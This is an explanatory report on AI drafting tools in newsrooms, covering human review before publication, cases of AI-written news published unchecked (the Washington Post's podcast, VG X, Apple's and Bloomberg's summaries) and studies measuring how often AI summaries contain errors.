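# AI drafting tools in newsrooms: human review before publication and the criteria for automatic publishing

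## What separates an AI drafting tool from one that publishes?

An AI drafting tool is software that writes text for a news organisation to publish, such as stories, summaries of finished articles, headlines and audio scripts. Most current tools run on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. News organisations automated some writing years before such models existed, chiefly company results and sports scores. The range of automated writing has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a machine can now produce a passable draft of most routine news items. Most newsrooms with written rules require a person to approve AI-drafted text before it is published.

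An AI drafting tool is assistive if its output reaches readers only after a named person has approved it. A newsroom is auto-publishing when it releases machine-written text without a person approving that item first. The same software can be used either way. A program that writes three summary bullets is assistive if it sends them to an editor for approval, but the newsroom is auto-publishing if the program posts them directly to the website.

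### One story, from notes to correction

Hannah Drown covers her home county for Cleveland.com, the website of the Plain Dealer in Ohio. Early in 2026 she was reporting that the county sheriff might have 41 cruisers repossessed. She sent her notes to the AI rewrite desk, and with its help they became a 600-word article, according to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. Any news item goes through much the same stages, and software can act at every one.

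The first stage is gathering source material. Drown gathered her own, but Cleveland.com also runs a tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings for possible news, and one of its alerts led her to a story about an overcrowded high school. When a tool like that misses something, the paper loses a story but doesn't print anything false.

Drafting is riskier because this is when the tool can fabricate a statement, quotation or detail that no source supports, an error often called a hallucination.

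The next step is pre-publication review, in which a reporter or editor checks an item before it goes out. Newsrooms can also use an automatic checker, a second program or model that accepts or rejects a draft before a person or the public sees it, but results so far are uneven. In *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review, Eileen O'Reilly of the news site Axios said the company had repeatedly tried to get its in-house editing tool to check facts, but the tool still misses errors and sometimes flags correct statements as wrong. The catch rate of any check, human or machine, is the share of errors in drafts that it finds. People checking machine text are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

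Approving a story is separate from checking it, though one person often does both in one sitting. An editor can find no mistakes in a story and still hold it because a second source hasn't called back or because it is unfair to someone. Approval also ties the story to someone with editorial responsibility, meaning a named person or publisher who must answer for it in law and to a press council.

Release itself is a click in the content management system, and any program with the right access can make it.

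The last difference is how errors are corrected. Bloomberg places AI summaries above some of its articles, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that a Google search turned up at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. One summary, on tariffs, lacked attribution for when the tariffs would start. To find errors without waiting for complaints, a newsroom can draw an audit sample, a random share of published items that people check closely. It will be most concerned with severe errors, meaning those that could harm a person, mislead readers on a material fact or require a formal correction.

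### Why a language model can add things its sources lack

A template system, the older kind of news automation, fills fixed sentences with values from a data feed. Someone writes a sentence such as "X reported a quarterly profit of Y, up from Z a year earlier" and adds a rule that changes "up" to "down" when Y is smaller than Z. The Associated Press built its automated earnings reports this way. Such a system can make mistakes, such as repeating a misplaced decimal point from the feed, but it cannot invent a quotation because it only fills in sentences that a person wrote. An editor can read every sentence pattern before the system goes live and can trace a wrong figure back to the feed or a faulty rule.

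A language model builds text a fragment at a time instead of filling slots. At each point it calculates which fragments are likely to come next, given the notes, the instruction and the text so far, and picks one of them. The notes strongly influence that calculation, so most of a draft usually matches them, but patterns from the model's training text influence it too. For example, a reporter's notes might paraphrase a mayor's view of a budget. Because budget stories tend to quote the mayor directly, a sentence in quotation marks is a likely continuation, and the model can produce a quote the mayor never said. The basic procedure has no step that checks the quote against the notes.

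In 2026, The New York Times corrected an article from Canada that had presented an AI-generated summary as a quotation from the opposition leader Pierre Poilievre, according to Realtid's *New York Times läxar upp frilansare*. A Wisconsin State Journal reporter lost her job after one of her stories included a business, its owner and a quote that a model had made up, an editor at the neighbouring outlet Wisconsin Watch told CJR. Cleveland.com's staff have found that quotes are what their model is most likely to get wrong, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

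With a template, an editor can approve a whole story class in advance because she has already seen the sentences. A story class is a narrowly defined kind of output, such as summaries of finished articles or football match reports, for which a newsroom grants or refuses permission. One good draft from a language model doesn't guarantee that the next will be good, so somebody has to read each item unless the newsroom has measured the model's error rate over many items. The newsroom can measure this without exposing readers to the errors by using a shadow run, a trial in which the tool produces finished items that staff score but do not publish.

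### A ladder of autonomy

Several arrangements fall between a spelling suggestion and a fully automatic news service. The list below orders tools by what people do before and after publication. This ordering is the report's own, not an industry standard.

1. Suggestions on a human text. The reporter writes and the tool proposes changes. Axios has one called Axiomizer, which offers sharper sentences and tidier grammar before the copy goes to an editor.
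2. A full draft that a person edits. Cleveland.com's rewrite desk works this way.
3. A chain of software agents that write, edit and check, with a person who comes in only at the end, to review the finished story and publish it. The Belgium-based publisher Mediahuis is trying this out.
4. Release with checks afterwards. VG X, an app from the Norwegian newspaper VG, seems to belong here: AI manages it almost entirely and editors request changes in the product itself, according to the Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026).
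5. Release with no routine check. Nobody looks unless someone complains. A reader chatbot ends up here if its newsroom stops monitoring the answers.

Chatbots show how easily a tool can go from being checked after publication to not being checked at all. Poynter's *Public AI ethics guidelines* (2025), a model policy that newsrooms can adapt, allows chatbot replies that no person has reviewed first, provided the editorial team regularly monitors the tool. That is demanding when a chatbot gives so many answers. Martin Schori, formerly head of AI at the Swedish tabloid Aftonbladet, told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions and that the paper hadn't received a single email about it. The lack of complaints is some evidence that readers tolerate the chatbot but little evidence that its answers were right, since a reader who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason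 to write in.

The Mediahuis trial is the most instructive case, because it keeps a person at the end and automates nearly everything before that. Mediahuis publishes around 25 titles, among them De Standaard and the Irish Independent, and employs some 2,000 journalists. Its head of AI strategy, Ana Jakimovska, described the experiment in London in February 2026, and Tobitt, in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting*, set out the sequence. (An agent, in the AP Stylebook's new entry as summarised by Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, is an AI system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution.)

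Mediahuis is building a large database of material from parliaments, news agencies, think tanks, companies and politicians' social media accounts. Commissioning agents, each familiar with one of the company's brands, select items that are relevant to that brand's audience and have public value. A writing agent drafts the story, a multimedia agent finds pictures, a legal agent checks the text, and a fact-checking agent flags anything worrying. A monitoring agent follows public discussion of the subject and, when opinion polarises, sends an editor the outline of a possible opinion piece. Finally, a human reviews the story and publishes it. Mediahuis wants to free reporters for what it calls signature journalism, the kind that involves knocking on doors. Jakimovska spoke of "very encouraging results", but Tobitt's account includes no error rate.

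Formally this is still an assistive tool, but the Mediahuis editor is in a very different position from Drown, who gathered the facts about the cruisers and would probably notice a quote nobody gave her. The editor receives a finished story on a subject and from sources that software chose, with a legal check and a fact check already attached. To review it properly, the editor would have to open the sources and start again, which would take up much of the time the system was meant to save.

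*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) divides editorial authority into three parts that help describe the difference: decision rights (who chooses what gets published), epistemic warrant (whose claims to knowledge count as legitimate) and responsibility (who can be held to account). In the Mediahuis chain, the human keeps the decision rights and the responsibility, but much of the epistemic warrant comes from the agents, a shift that Sorrentino and colleagues would expect.

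An interpretive review of some 200 works argues that editorial judgment shifts to language models without anyone deciding that it should, because of automation bias and the tool's place in the workflow. The review does not measure how far this shift goes in any one newsroom.

Engineers have been drawing up scales of this kind since the 1970s. The best known, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels in the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves. One level higher, it gives the human a limited time to veto. Above that, it acts first and informs the human afterwards, and at the top it ignores the human altogether. Cleveland.com and Mediahuis would share the level at which the human approves, because the scale grades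 who authorises an action, not how much that person knows about it. The newsroom ladder lacks the timed veto, which a publisher could easily build by having an item go live in ten minutes unless an editor stops it. Parasuraman and his co-authors also graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Mediahuis is automating most of the first three and leaving the last to a person.

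### The Express Desk in Cleveland

Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025, and Joshua Newman had started the job by mid-January. The job is modeled on the old newspaper rewrite desk, whose staff took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. Reporters now send Newman their typed notes and quotes, and he prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT, supplied by the parent company Advance Local, to write the article. Newman checks the draft, including the quotes, against what the reporter sent, and then the reporter does the final read. Most of the articles are short, plain news from three suburban counties, and some are just rewritten press releases. When the reporter did little more than forward a release or a transcript, the byline also includes "Advance Local Express Desk".

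Quinn's main reason is time. *AI-boosting editor blasts J-schools as being out of touch* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes at length from his February 2026 column, in which he wrote that taking writing off reporters' hands had freed an extra workday a week for each of them, which they spend meeting people. His newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and it had closed most of its outlying bureaus. Another reason was that earlier AI tools had found so many possible stories that reporters were spending more time typing than ever, CJR reported.

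Accounts of the reporters' workload differ somewhat. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that reporters produce the same number of stories a week as before. Quinn told The Spokesman-Review that the reporters on the three counties are now expected to file four a day. Both could be true if those reporters were already filing at that pace, but four drafts a day is a lot to check for someone who is also expected to meet sources such as the police chief in person.

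Much of the criticism concerned the craft of reporting. Many journalists objected that a reporter who only files notes becomes a stenographer, according to the American Press Institute's *We need to learn to talk about AI*. Staff members who spoke anonymously worried that younger colleagues would lose their training, and one claimed that the AI stories have minimal guardrails despite what the paper says about editing. Quinn rejects that claim and says a reporter and an editor review every AI story. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, said today's tools struggle to judge how credible a source is, what matters to a particular community and what the main point of a story should be. Fact-checking would not solve this problem, because a draft can be accurate in every sentence and still lead with the wrong thing. Drown responds that she still outlines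 the story and decides what the news is.

Atassi acknowledged that the model fabricates but said, about six weeks into the experiment, that no such error had reached publication. That is the newsroom's own count. One strength of the design is that the reporter who did the interviews reads the draft last. This check is weakest for drafts based on forwarded press releases and transcripts, where the reporter may know little more than the model was given.

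### What newsroom rules allow

Cleveland.com is unusual, since CJR found that most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban generative AI for writing. NPR's ban goes further than most. Staff may not use AI to create stories, newscasts, podcasts or scripts, or to edit content, according to the public editor's column in NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*. The ban on editing seems to rule out even a tool like Axiomizer. NPR allows AI for transcription and for searching large sets of documents, but a person has to review the results. MIT Technology Review promises that its writers do not use generative AI to draft any part of an article, while the Texas Tribune leaves room for AI text that has been rigorously verified and edited, as OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* notes.

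Financial Times editor Roula Khalaf told readers in a 2023 letter, reposted as *An Opinion on Artificial Intelligence*, that humans would go on reporting and writing the paper's journalism. Lohn and Simon (2025), one of whom works at the FT, interviewed 12 of its senior managers and found that it handles openness about AI through a mix of policy, process and practice that varies with the context. Khalaf's promise was about staff, but the paper also has to deal with AI use by outside contributors. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor's Anti-Trump Article* reported that the FT added a note about AI use to the professor's article three days after publishing it. At The New York Times, staff have approved AI tools and separate guidelines, but freelancers may not use such tools to draft, edit or rephrase their copy, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over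 AI use following string of accidents* (2026).

The Associated Press has widened the permitted uses of AI while keeping its requirement for human review. Its first rules, in 2023, told staff to treat AI output as "unvetted source material" and not to create publishable content with ChatGPT. AP's later *Updates to generative AI standards* allowed Spanish translations, story summaries and headlines, with a staff member editing each as necessary before publication. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), the July 2026 revision adds early-stage research and help with grammar and search optimisation, and a journalist must still review all AI output. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, concluded from the organisations' public documents that Reuters and the BBC also require human review.

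Bloomberg's statements leave unclear whether an editor reviews every AI summary before publication. Laura Zelenko, its head of editorial standards, told CJR that nothing gets published "without human oversight" and that journalists should not use AI to write or edit a story from scratch. Bloomberg nonetheless publishes the AI summaries described earlier, and said that journalists have full control over whether one appears. That could mean that an editor reads every summary before release, which is pre-publication review, or only that an editor can switch one off, which is not.

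The Washington Times is among the more permissive of the organisations that keep human review. Its *AI policy* allows reports generated entirely by AI, provided editors review and approve each one. At a Copenhagen conference in 2026, VG's editor, Gard Steiro, argued that news organisations should stop experimenting with AI and start scaling its use, because startups will overtake publishers that leave its potential unused. He also called for more investment in meeting people face to face, which he thinks AI cannot replace.

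Nearly all these rules require "review", but few newsrooms spell out what a reviewer has to do. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation that draws on 30 research papers, found that policies commonly call for human supervision and verification but seldom specify concrete steps or a clear oversight mechanism. Claudia Báez, a consultant who works with Latin American newsrooms and contributed to the briefing, described journalists there using personal AI accounts without oversight, so the "human in the loop" is a concept rather than a working safety measure. She pointed to the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, where AI-generated misinformation went unnoticed for months.

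## What happens when AI-written news goes out unchecked?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from four products: a personalised podcast at The Washington Post, VG's app VG X, Apple's summaries of news notifications, and Bloomberg's summaries of its own articles. All four rewrote journalism that people had already reported and edited, so the errors came from the rewriting. The Post, VG and Apple released items to the public without an editor reading them first, though an editor may have read Bloomberg's.

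### The Washington Post's personalised podcast

The Washington Post added "Your Personal Podcast" to its mobile app on December 10, 2025. Software picked about four top stories for each user, based on what they had read and listened to and the topics they followed. Two synthetic hosts took turns summarising the stories in a chatty tone, spending less than two minutes on each. Users could change the topics, swap the hosts and choose a length of four to eight minutes, and the episode changed during the day as news came in, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*.

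Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, described the production process to NPR (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create*). One language model turned a Post article into a short script, a second checked the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice read the final version aloud. She mentioned no editor, so the Post was apparently publishing automatically, with the second model as the only check.

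The company knew before launch that the scripts were poor. In three rounds of testing, staff marked each script publishable or not, and between 68% and 84% failed. Tani (2025) made the results public in *‘Iterate through’*, published on the news site Semafor. The company had told testers to fail any script they were unsure about, "as a precaution", because it wanted as full a list of problems as possible.

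Those percentages reflect testers' judgments of quality, so a script could fail for a misleading tone as well as for a false quote. Testers were also instructed to fail any script they were unsure about. The share of scripts with a factual error was probably lower, though nobody outside the Post can say by how much. But the testers were judging whether a script could be published as it stood, which is what matters most for automatic publishing. Kattleman's description suggests one script per story. If so, and if failures were independent across stories, about 99 in 100 four-story episodes would have contained at least one failing script, even in the best round.

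The reviewers also wrote that more small changes to the prompt were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". The product review team recommended releasing the tool anyway. The team said it would "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors.

Staff found such errors within 48 hours, and four people at the Post described them to Tani for *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025). The mildest were mispronunciations. The serious ones were invented quotes, misattributed quotes, and added commentary, such as treating a source's opinion as the Post's position. The second model evidently caught none of these. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, told colleagues that the mistakes were "frustrating for all of us", and another editor wrote that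 a serious paper would pull the tool immediately. Some in the newsroom said a human journalist would lose their job for the same errors.

The Post kept the podcast running. A spokesperson said that digital products go through a beta stage and that only those that succeed with customers get a full launch, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. Some of the product team saw errors as a normal part of testing a new feature. This defence has some merit, since the Post did label the podcast a beta, and a product executive at a rival organisation told Semafor that users often ask for personalisation.

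But the comparison with ordinary software is weak, because people testing a new app can usually tell when it crashes, while listeners can't hear that a quote is invented. The person misquoted also never agreed to take part in a test. The Post's measures of success wouldn't have exposed the problem either. Kattleman told Digiday that her team would track how often people came back and how much they engaged, and a fluent podcast with an invented quote could do well on both.

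The Post's podcast was still in the app in mid-June 2026, according to Digiday's *AI podcast experiments march on with Forbes’ new daily audio briefing*. Forbes had by then launched its own AI audio briefing and said it had learned from the Post's trouble, so a person checks each episode before it goes out. Forbes can do this because it makes one five-minute episode a day for all listeners. To do the same, the Post would need an editor to listen to every user's version.

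### VG X

VG X runs day and night with no editors on shift, and it has no fixed front page or standard article format, according to Ulrike Langer, who writes the media newsletter News Machines. A clustering engine scans incoming articles and videos, groups them by meaning, and starts a new story for any that don't belong to an existing one. A set of agents then writes the text.

At the Nordic AI in Media Summit in 2026, VG's editor, Gard Steiro, showed other news executives what had gone wrong with the app. It had presented news about a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news and published a summary that included some of the system's internal reasoning, the notes a model writes while working out an answer. It had also published one story in a mixture of Norwegian and Swedish and described the king of Sweden as Norway's head of state.

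A Norwegian editor would have spotted any of these errors in seconds. A fact-checking program might have caught only the one about the king, since every sentence in the celebrity story could have been accurate. Three of the four failures involve Sweden, which suggests a single weakness in telling Norway and Sweden apart, though Langer doesn't give a cause.

An AI tool's working notes left in a published article are an especially strong sign that nobody read it. In April 2026 the website Space Daily ran an article that began "Now I have all the verified sources I need". The news site Futurism found it, and *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) included it in a running list of AI mistakes. Space Daily's owner, Brown Brothers Media, now says that human editors review and approve its articles.

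VG treated its app, VG X, as an experiment and kept it separate from its main product. Steiro calls such projects speedboats, small teams that can try things and fail without endangering readers' trust in the main brand. He said the app's user experience wasn't great yet and the app probably wouldn't survive. The Post, by contrast, put its podcast near the top of the app its subscribers already used.

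One part of VG X, the clustering engine, now runs on VG's main product, where returning readers get a personal summary of what has changed since their last visit. An editor can't easily approve that text in advance, because it depends on when each reader last visited.

### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024 Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the UK. One of its AI features condensed a group of phone notifications into a short summary. That week some iPhone users received an alert under the BBC's logo that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The alert's two other BBC headlines, on Syria and South Korea, were correct (Johnson, 2024, *New Apple AI Tool Botches a Serious News Headline*), so a reader who already knew they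 were true had more reason to believe the false one.

No editor had a chance to stop the false alert. As the programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood it, a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, neither Apple nor the BBC could see the text before the user did. It was also unclear how many people had received the alert, according to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*.

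One later alert announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it, and another falsely claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Very short summaries can also make a true headline false by leaving out a word. Apple's software shortened a New York Times headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "Netanyahu arrested".

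The BBC complained in December. Apple didn't respond until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics said a label wasn't enough. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps in mid-January, about a month after the complaint. The campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, though human newsrooms don't meet that standard either.

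Apple brought the summaries back six months later in a test version of iOS 26, its phone software, and let users choose whether to have them for news apps, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). It italicised the summaries and added a way to report bad ones. It also warned users in red text that summarising might change a headline's meaning, ending with "Verify information", according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. Strange summaries soon appeared again, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*.

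The Post's app also tells podcast listeners to "verify information". The advice is honest but not very practical, since people use summaries to avoid reading the full article.

### Bloomberg's article summaries

On January 15, 2025, Bloomberg began placing three AI-written bullet points above news stories on its terminal, the data service it sells to financial professionals (Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries*). By the end of March, it had corrected at least three dozen summaries, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Price (2025) in *NY Times*.

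A Bloomberg scoop correctly said that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its AI summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times reported that another summary, on a sale of steel mills, wrongly said the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans. Both count as severe errors because Bloomberg's customers trade on details like these.

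Bloomberg promised human oversight, but it is unclear whether an editor read those summaries before publication. The company said its subject experts evaluate the summaries, but it described this as a way of refining the model, which experts could do after publication. The Norwegian public broadcaster NRK explicitly states in a note with each AI summary that its journalists reviewed the content before publication, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*. If Bloomberg's editors did read every summary first, its three dozen corrections are evidence of weak review rather than of the effects of publishing without review.

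Bloomberg said in its defence that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards, but it didn't say how it had arrived at that figure. If the figure is accurate, three dozen substandard summaries would imply about 3,600 in all. If Bloomberg had published more than that, some substandard summaries were probably still up without a correction.

### The missing successes

Cases like these come to light because something went wrong. In the trade publication Press Gazette, Tobitt collects AI mistakes and invites readers to send in more, but there is no comparable list of automated summaries that were right. The four products therefore don't show how often unreviewed AI news fails, which would have to be measured by auditing a sample.

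Which failures come to light depends on who is watching. Yahoo released almost the same podcast product as the Post in the same week, according to Tani, but it drew far less attention. Yahoo's scripts may have been better, or it may have had fewer unhappy journalists listening for errors and passing internal documents to a reporter.

The cases also do not show how many of these errors a human check would have prevented. Business Insider had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories under human editors by December 2025, and one still needed a minor correction. That is too few stories for a useful comparison, but it shows that reviewed stories can contain errors too.

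Apple's errors came from a small model running on a phone in 2024, so they are weak evidence of the errors a much larger model would make today. The way the errors spread is more likely to apply to newer models, because it depends mostly on how the product releases text.

### Why automated errors spread

Because the same model and instructions produce every item, a fault in either can show up anywhere. A reporter who misreads a court document gets one story wrong, but a model that tends to present a source's opinion as the newspaper's can do so in any item that includes a strongly worded quote. The number of errors also grows with volume. If 99% of summaries met the required standard, the rate Bloomberg claims, a publisher releasing 500 a day would put out five substandard ones daily.

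When errors share a cause, a single repair should improve every later item. That works well for template systems, whose faults are easy to trace. It worked less well at the Post, whose reviewers saw little hope in further small changes to the prompt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recursive Press Freedom as the Capacity to Control and Learn from Mistakes* argues that a free press has to be able to find, explain and correct its own errors, and that generative AI threatens this ability because newsrooms don't know enough about how the systems they use work. The 2024 essay makes a theoretical case, but the Post's experience fits it.

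Automated errors can also appear under the name of a trusted news outlet that didn't make them. Apple's software wrote the Mangione alert, but the alert appeared to come from the BBC's own app, and readers had no obvious way to tell whose mistake it was. A journalist's name can also appear on work that isn't theirs. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter at the Plain Dealer in Cleveland, complained that her byline had appeared on a Cleveland.com story while she was on her honeymoon. She said she hadn't written or reviewed any of it. Someone else may well have reviewed the story. The site replaced her name with that of its AI-assisted Express Desk and said it had added her byline in error.

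Readers can also see an error before it is corrected, a problem that predates language models. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times's earthquake program, Quakebot, reported a 1925 earthquake as new. A correction to a web article reaches people who open the page later, but a phone alert has usually been read within a minute, and the people who saw it may never open the corrected article.

The Post's podcast had a similar weakness. Its episodes changed through the day, so a listener could hear an invented quote in the morning and find a different episode in its place by evening. The Post normally issues a correction when a story contains an error, and its newsroom union asked why the paper would support a technology it held to a lower standard.

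Other outlets can copy a mistake before anyone corrects it. None of the four cases includes a documented example, so this is a risk rather than a finding. Amazon's Alexa assistant now makes podcast-style episodes on request from more than 200 news publications, including the Post, according to Amazon's *Alexa Podcasts*. An error in one of those publications could be repeated in an episode that no journalist has checked.

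Human reporters can spread falsehoods this way as well. Tobitt reports that outlets including Forbes, Vice and Tom's Guide quoted a supposed art therapist more than 30 times in a few months before a service that connects journalists with experts found that her details were false and removed her profile. Once a few well-known outlets have quoted a person, the next reporter who looks that person up finds what seems to be a track record.

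Personalised text is the hardest to check, because there may be no shared version for an editor to read. The Reuters Institute reported that Shuwei Fang, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, told the Copenhagen summit that news could move from making products in advance to making them for each user on demand. The Post's podcast already came close to that. Its episodes varied by topic, host, length and time of day, so two subscribers might never hear the same one, and a colleague who tried to confirm an error on another phone might get a script without it.

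When a reader complains about an ordinary article, the editor can look at the same page. With a personalised episode, the editor can investigate only if the publisher has kept the exact script the listener heard and the articles the software used to write it. The text of Apple's alerts was on users' phones, so the BBC depended on people taking screenshots before they swiped the alerts away.

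## How often are AI drafts wrong, and compared with what?

To measure how often AI drafts are wrong, researchers have to check a set of AI texts, good and bad, against a single definition of an error. Published error rates range from under 3% to over 80% because studies define errors differently and test different tasks.

### Six kinds of error

Most of what goes wrong in AI-written news falls under six headings. Several of the examples below are answers from public chatbots, which journalists rated for EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). (EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.)

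- Wrong fact. The text gets a name, number, date or event wrong. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when the new investigation had begun during his appeal. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called it unfair to the police.
- Fabricated quotation. The text puts words in quotation marks that nobody said. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, Perplexity made up two quotes and changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".
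- Wrong attribution. The text credits a statement to the wrong person, or to nobody. ChatGPT had Volodymyr Zelensky calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited correctly gave those words to one of his ministers.
- Lost context. The words may be accurate, but the reader lacks something needed to understand them. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical radio segment as if it were reporting.
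- Slanted wording. The text takes a side or a tone that its source didn't. For Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, reporters listened to podcasts that Google's NotebookLM had made from their own stories. Gabriela Flores said the one based on her neutral article about two New York infrastructure projects "sort of took the perspective of the protesters".
- Material omission. The text leaves out something important. Flores's podcast concentrated on just one of the two projects.

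Any of these errors can be trivial or severe, and some are much easier to count than others. A researcher can find wrong facts and invented quotes by comparing each sentence of a summary with the original article, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. Most automatic tests therefore miss omissions entirely.

Researchers also disagree about additions that happen to be true, which only strict tests count as errors. Miranda Dunlap, an education reporter, listened to the podcast version of her flooding story and heard an explanation of flood prevention methods that she hadn't written about. The explanation may have been correct, but she said she would have to go back to the primary sources to be sure.

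### Summaries of a text the model has been given

Summarising a finished article is the easiest newsroom task to measure, because everything the summary needs is in the article. The largest test from 2026 is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, by Xia, Batorski and colleagues. In February and March 2026, they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, using the summary features that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet offer to readers. A language model, GPT-5.5, then split each summary into sentences and classified each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it or unverifiable from it.

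In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. The subject made little difference, as 85.7% of sentences were supported for stories about courts and 80.7% for stories about guns. The researchers read 90 summaries by hand and found that most of the inaccuracies were loose wording or added background that tended to be true. They estimated that made-up claims accounted for less than 1% of all sentences.

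That low rate is per sentence, but an editor approves whole summaries, and the 90 that the researchers read averaged about ten sentences each. At that length, made-up claims could appear in nearly one summary in ten and contradicted sentences in up to one in four. The shares are lower if errors cluster in the same summaries. Many of the contradictions were minor, such as mixing up singular and plural when attributing a fact.

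GPT-5.5's labels matched human ones on 94% of the sentences the researchers checked. The 6% that didn't match is more than the 2.5% of sentences found to be contradicted, so the 2.5% figure is less certain than the large sample suggests. Whether a paraphrase has gone too far is often a matter of opinion, and even the two human annotators initially agreed on only 87% of the sentences they both labelled.

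When a page showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out, instead of the article, the assistant sometimes wrote a plausible summary anyway. Xia and colleagues excluded such summaries from these rates, which removed about 630 from Chrome but only seven each from Edge and Comet. A newsroom tool could fail in the same way if an article didn't load, and a sentence-level error rate wouldn't show it.

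The browser study also measured slant, which most accuracy tests don't measure. The summaries were usually calmer than the articles. They toned down anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it, and only 2.6% of ideologically neutral articles got a slanted summary. But articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary 41.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for articles hostile to Republicans. The researchers suspect that this difference simply reflects how articles express the two attitudes. A newspaper would still want to know about it before publishing the summaries under its own name.

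The browsers used default settings, but a newsroom can tell a model to use only the source text. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, does this in its public test. In late 2025 it had models summarise more than 7,700 texts and told them to use only the passage and infer nothing. Its detector scored each summary from 0 to 1 and counted anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

The lowest rate was 3.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was new and much better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. A newsroom therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the most faithful. The models did worse on long and complex texts, and about half of the collection counts as complex (one sample comes from a computer chip manual), so ordinary news stories would probably produce lower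 rates.

This test replaced an easier 1,000-text test from 2023, on which the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Rates on the new test are much higher, mainly because its texts are harder, so a low rate on the old test is weak evidence of how a model performs today. The detector is also a weak point. The Vectara paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) acknowledges limitations in existing detection methods and proposes a judge that works from human-labelled examples, but the late-2025 ranking still used Vectara's original type of detector.

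### Answers drawn from many documents

Error rates rise when a model has to find the relevant material before writing about it. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) assembled 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, to imitate a reporter's research project. Half were news articles and nearly all the rest were legal papers. In July and August 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions, varying the number of documents each tool received. The questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular court cases.

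Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. With only 10 or 15 answers per tool, that gap could be due to chance. Only one researcher coded the answers, and the team describes its figures as directional.

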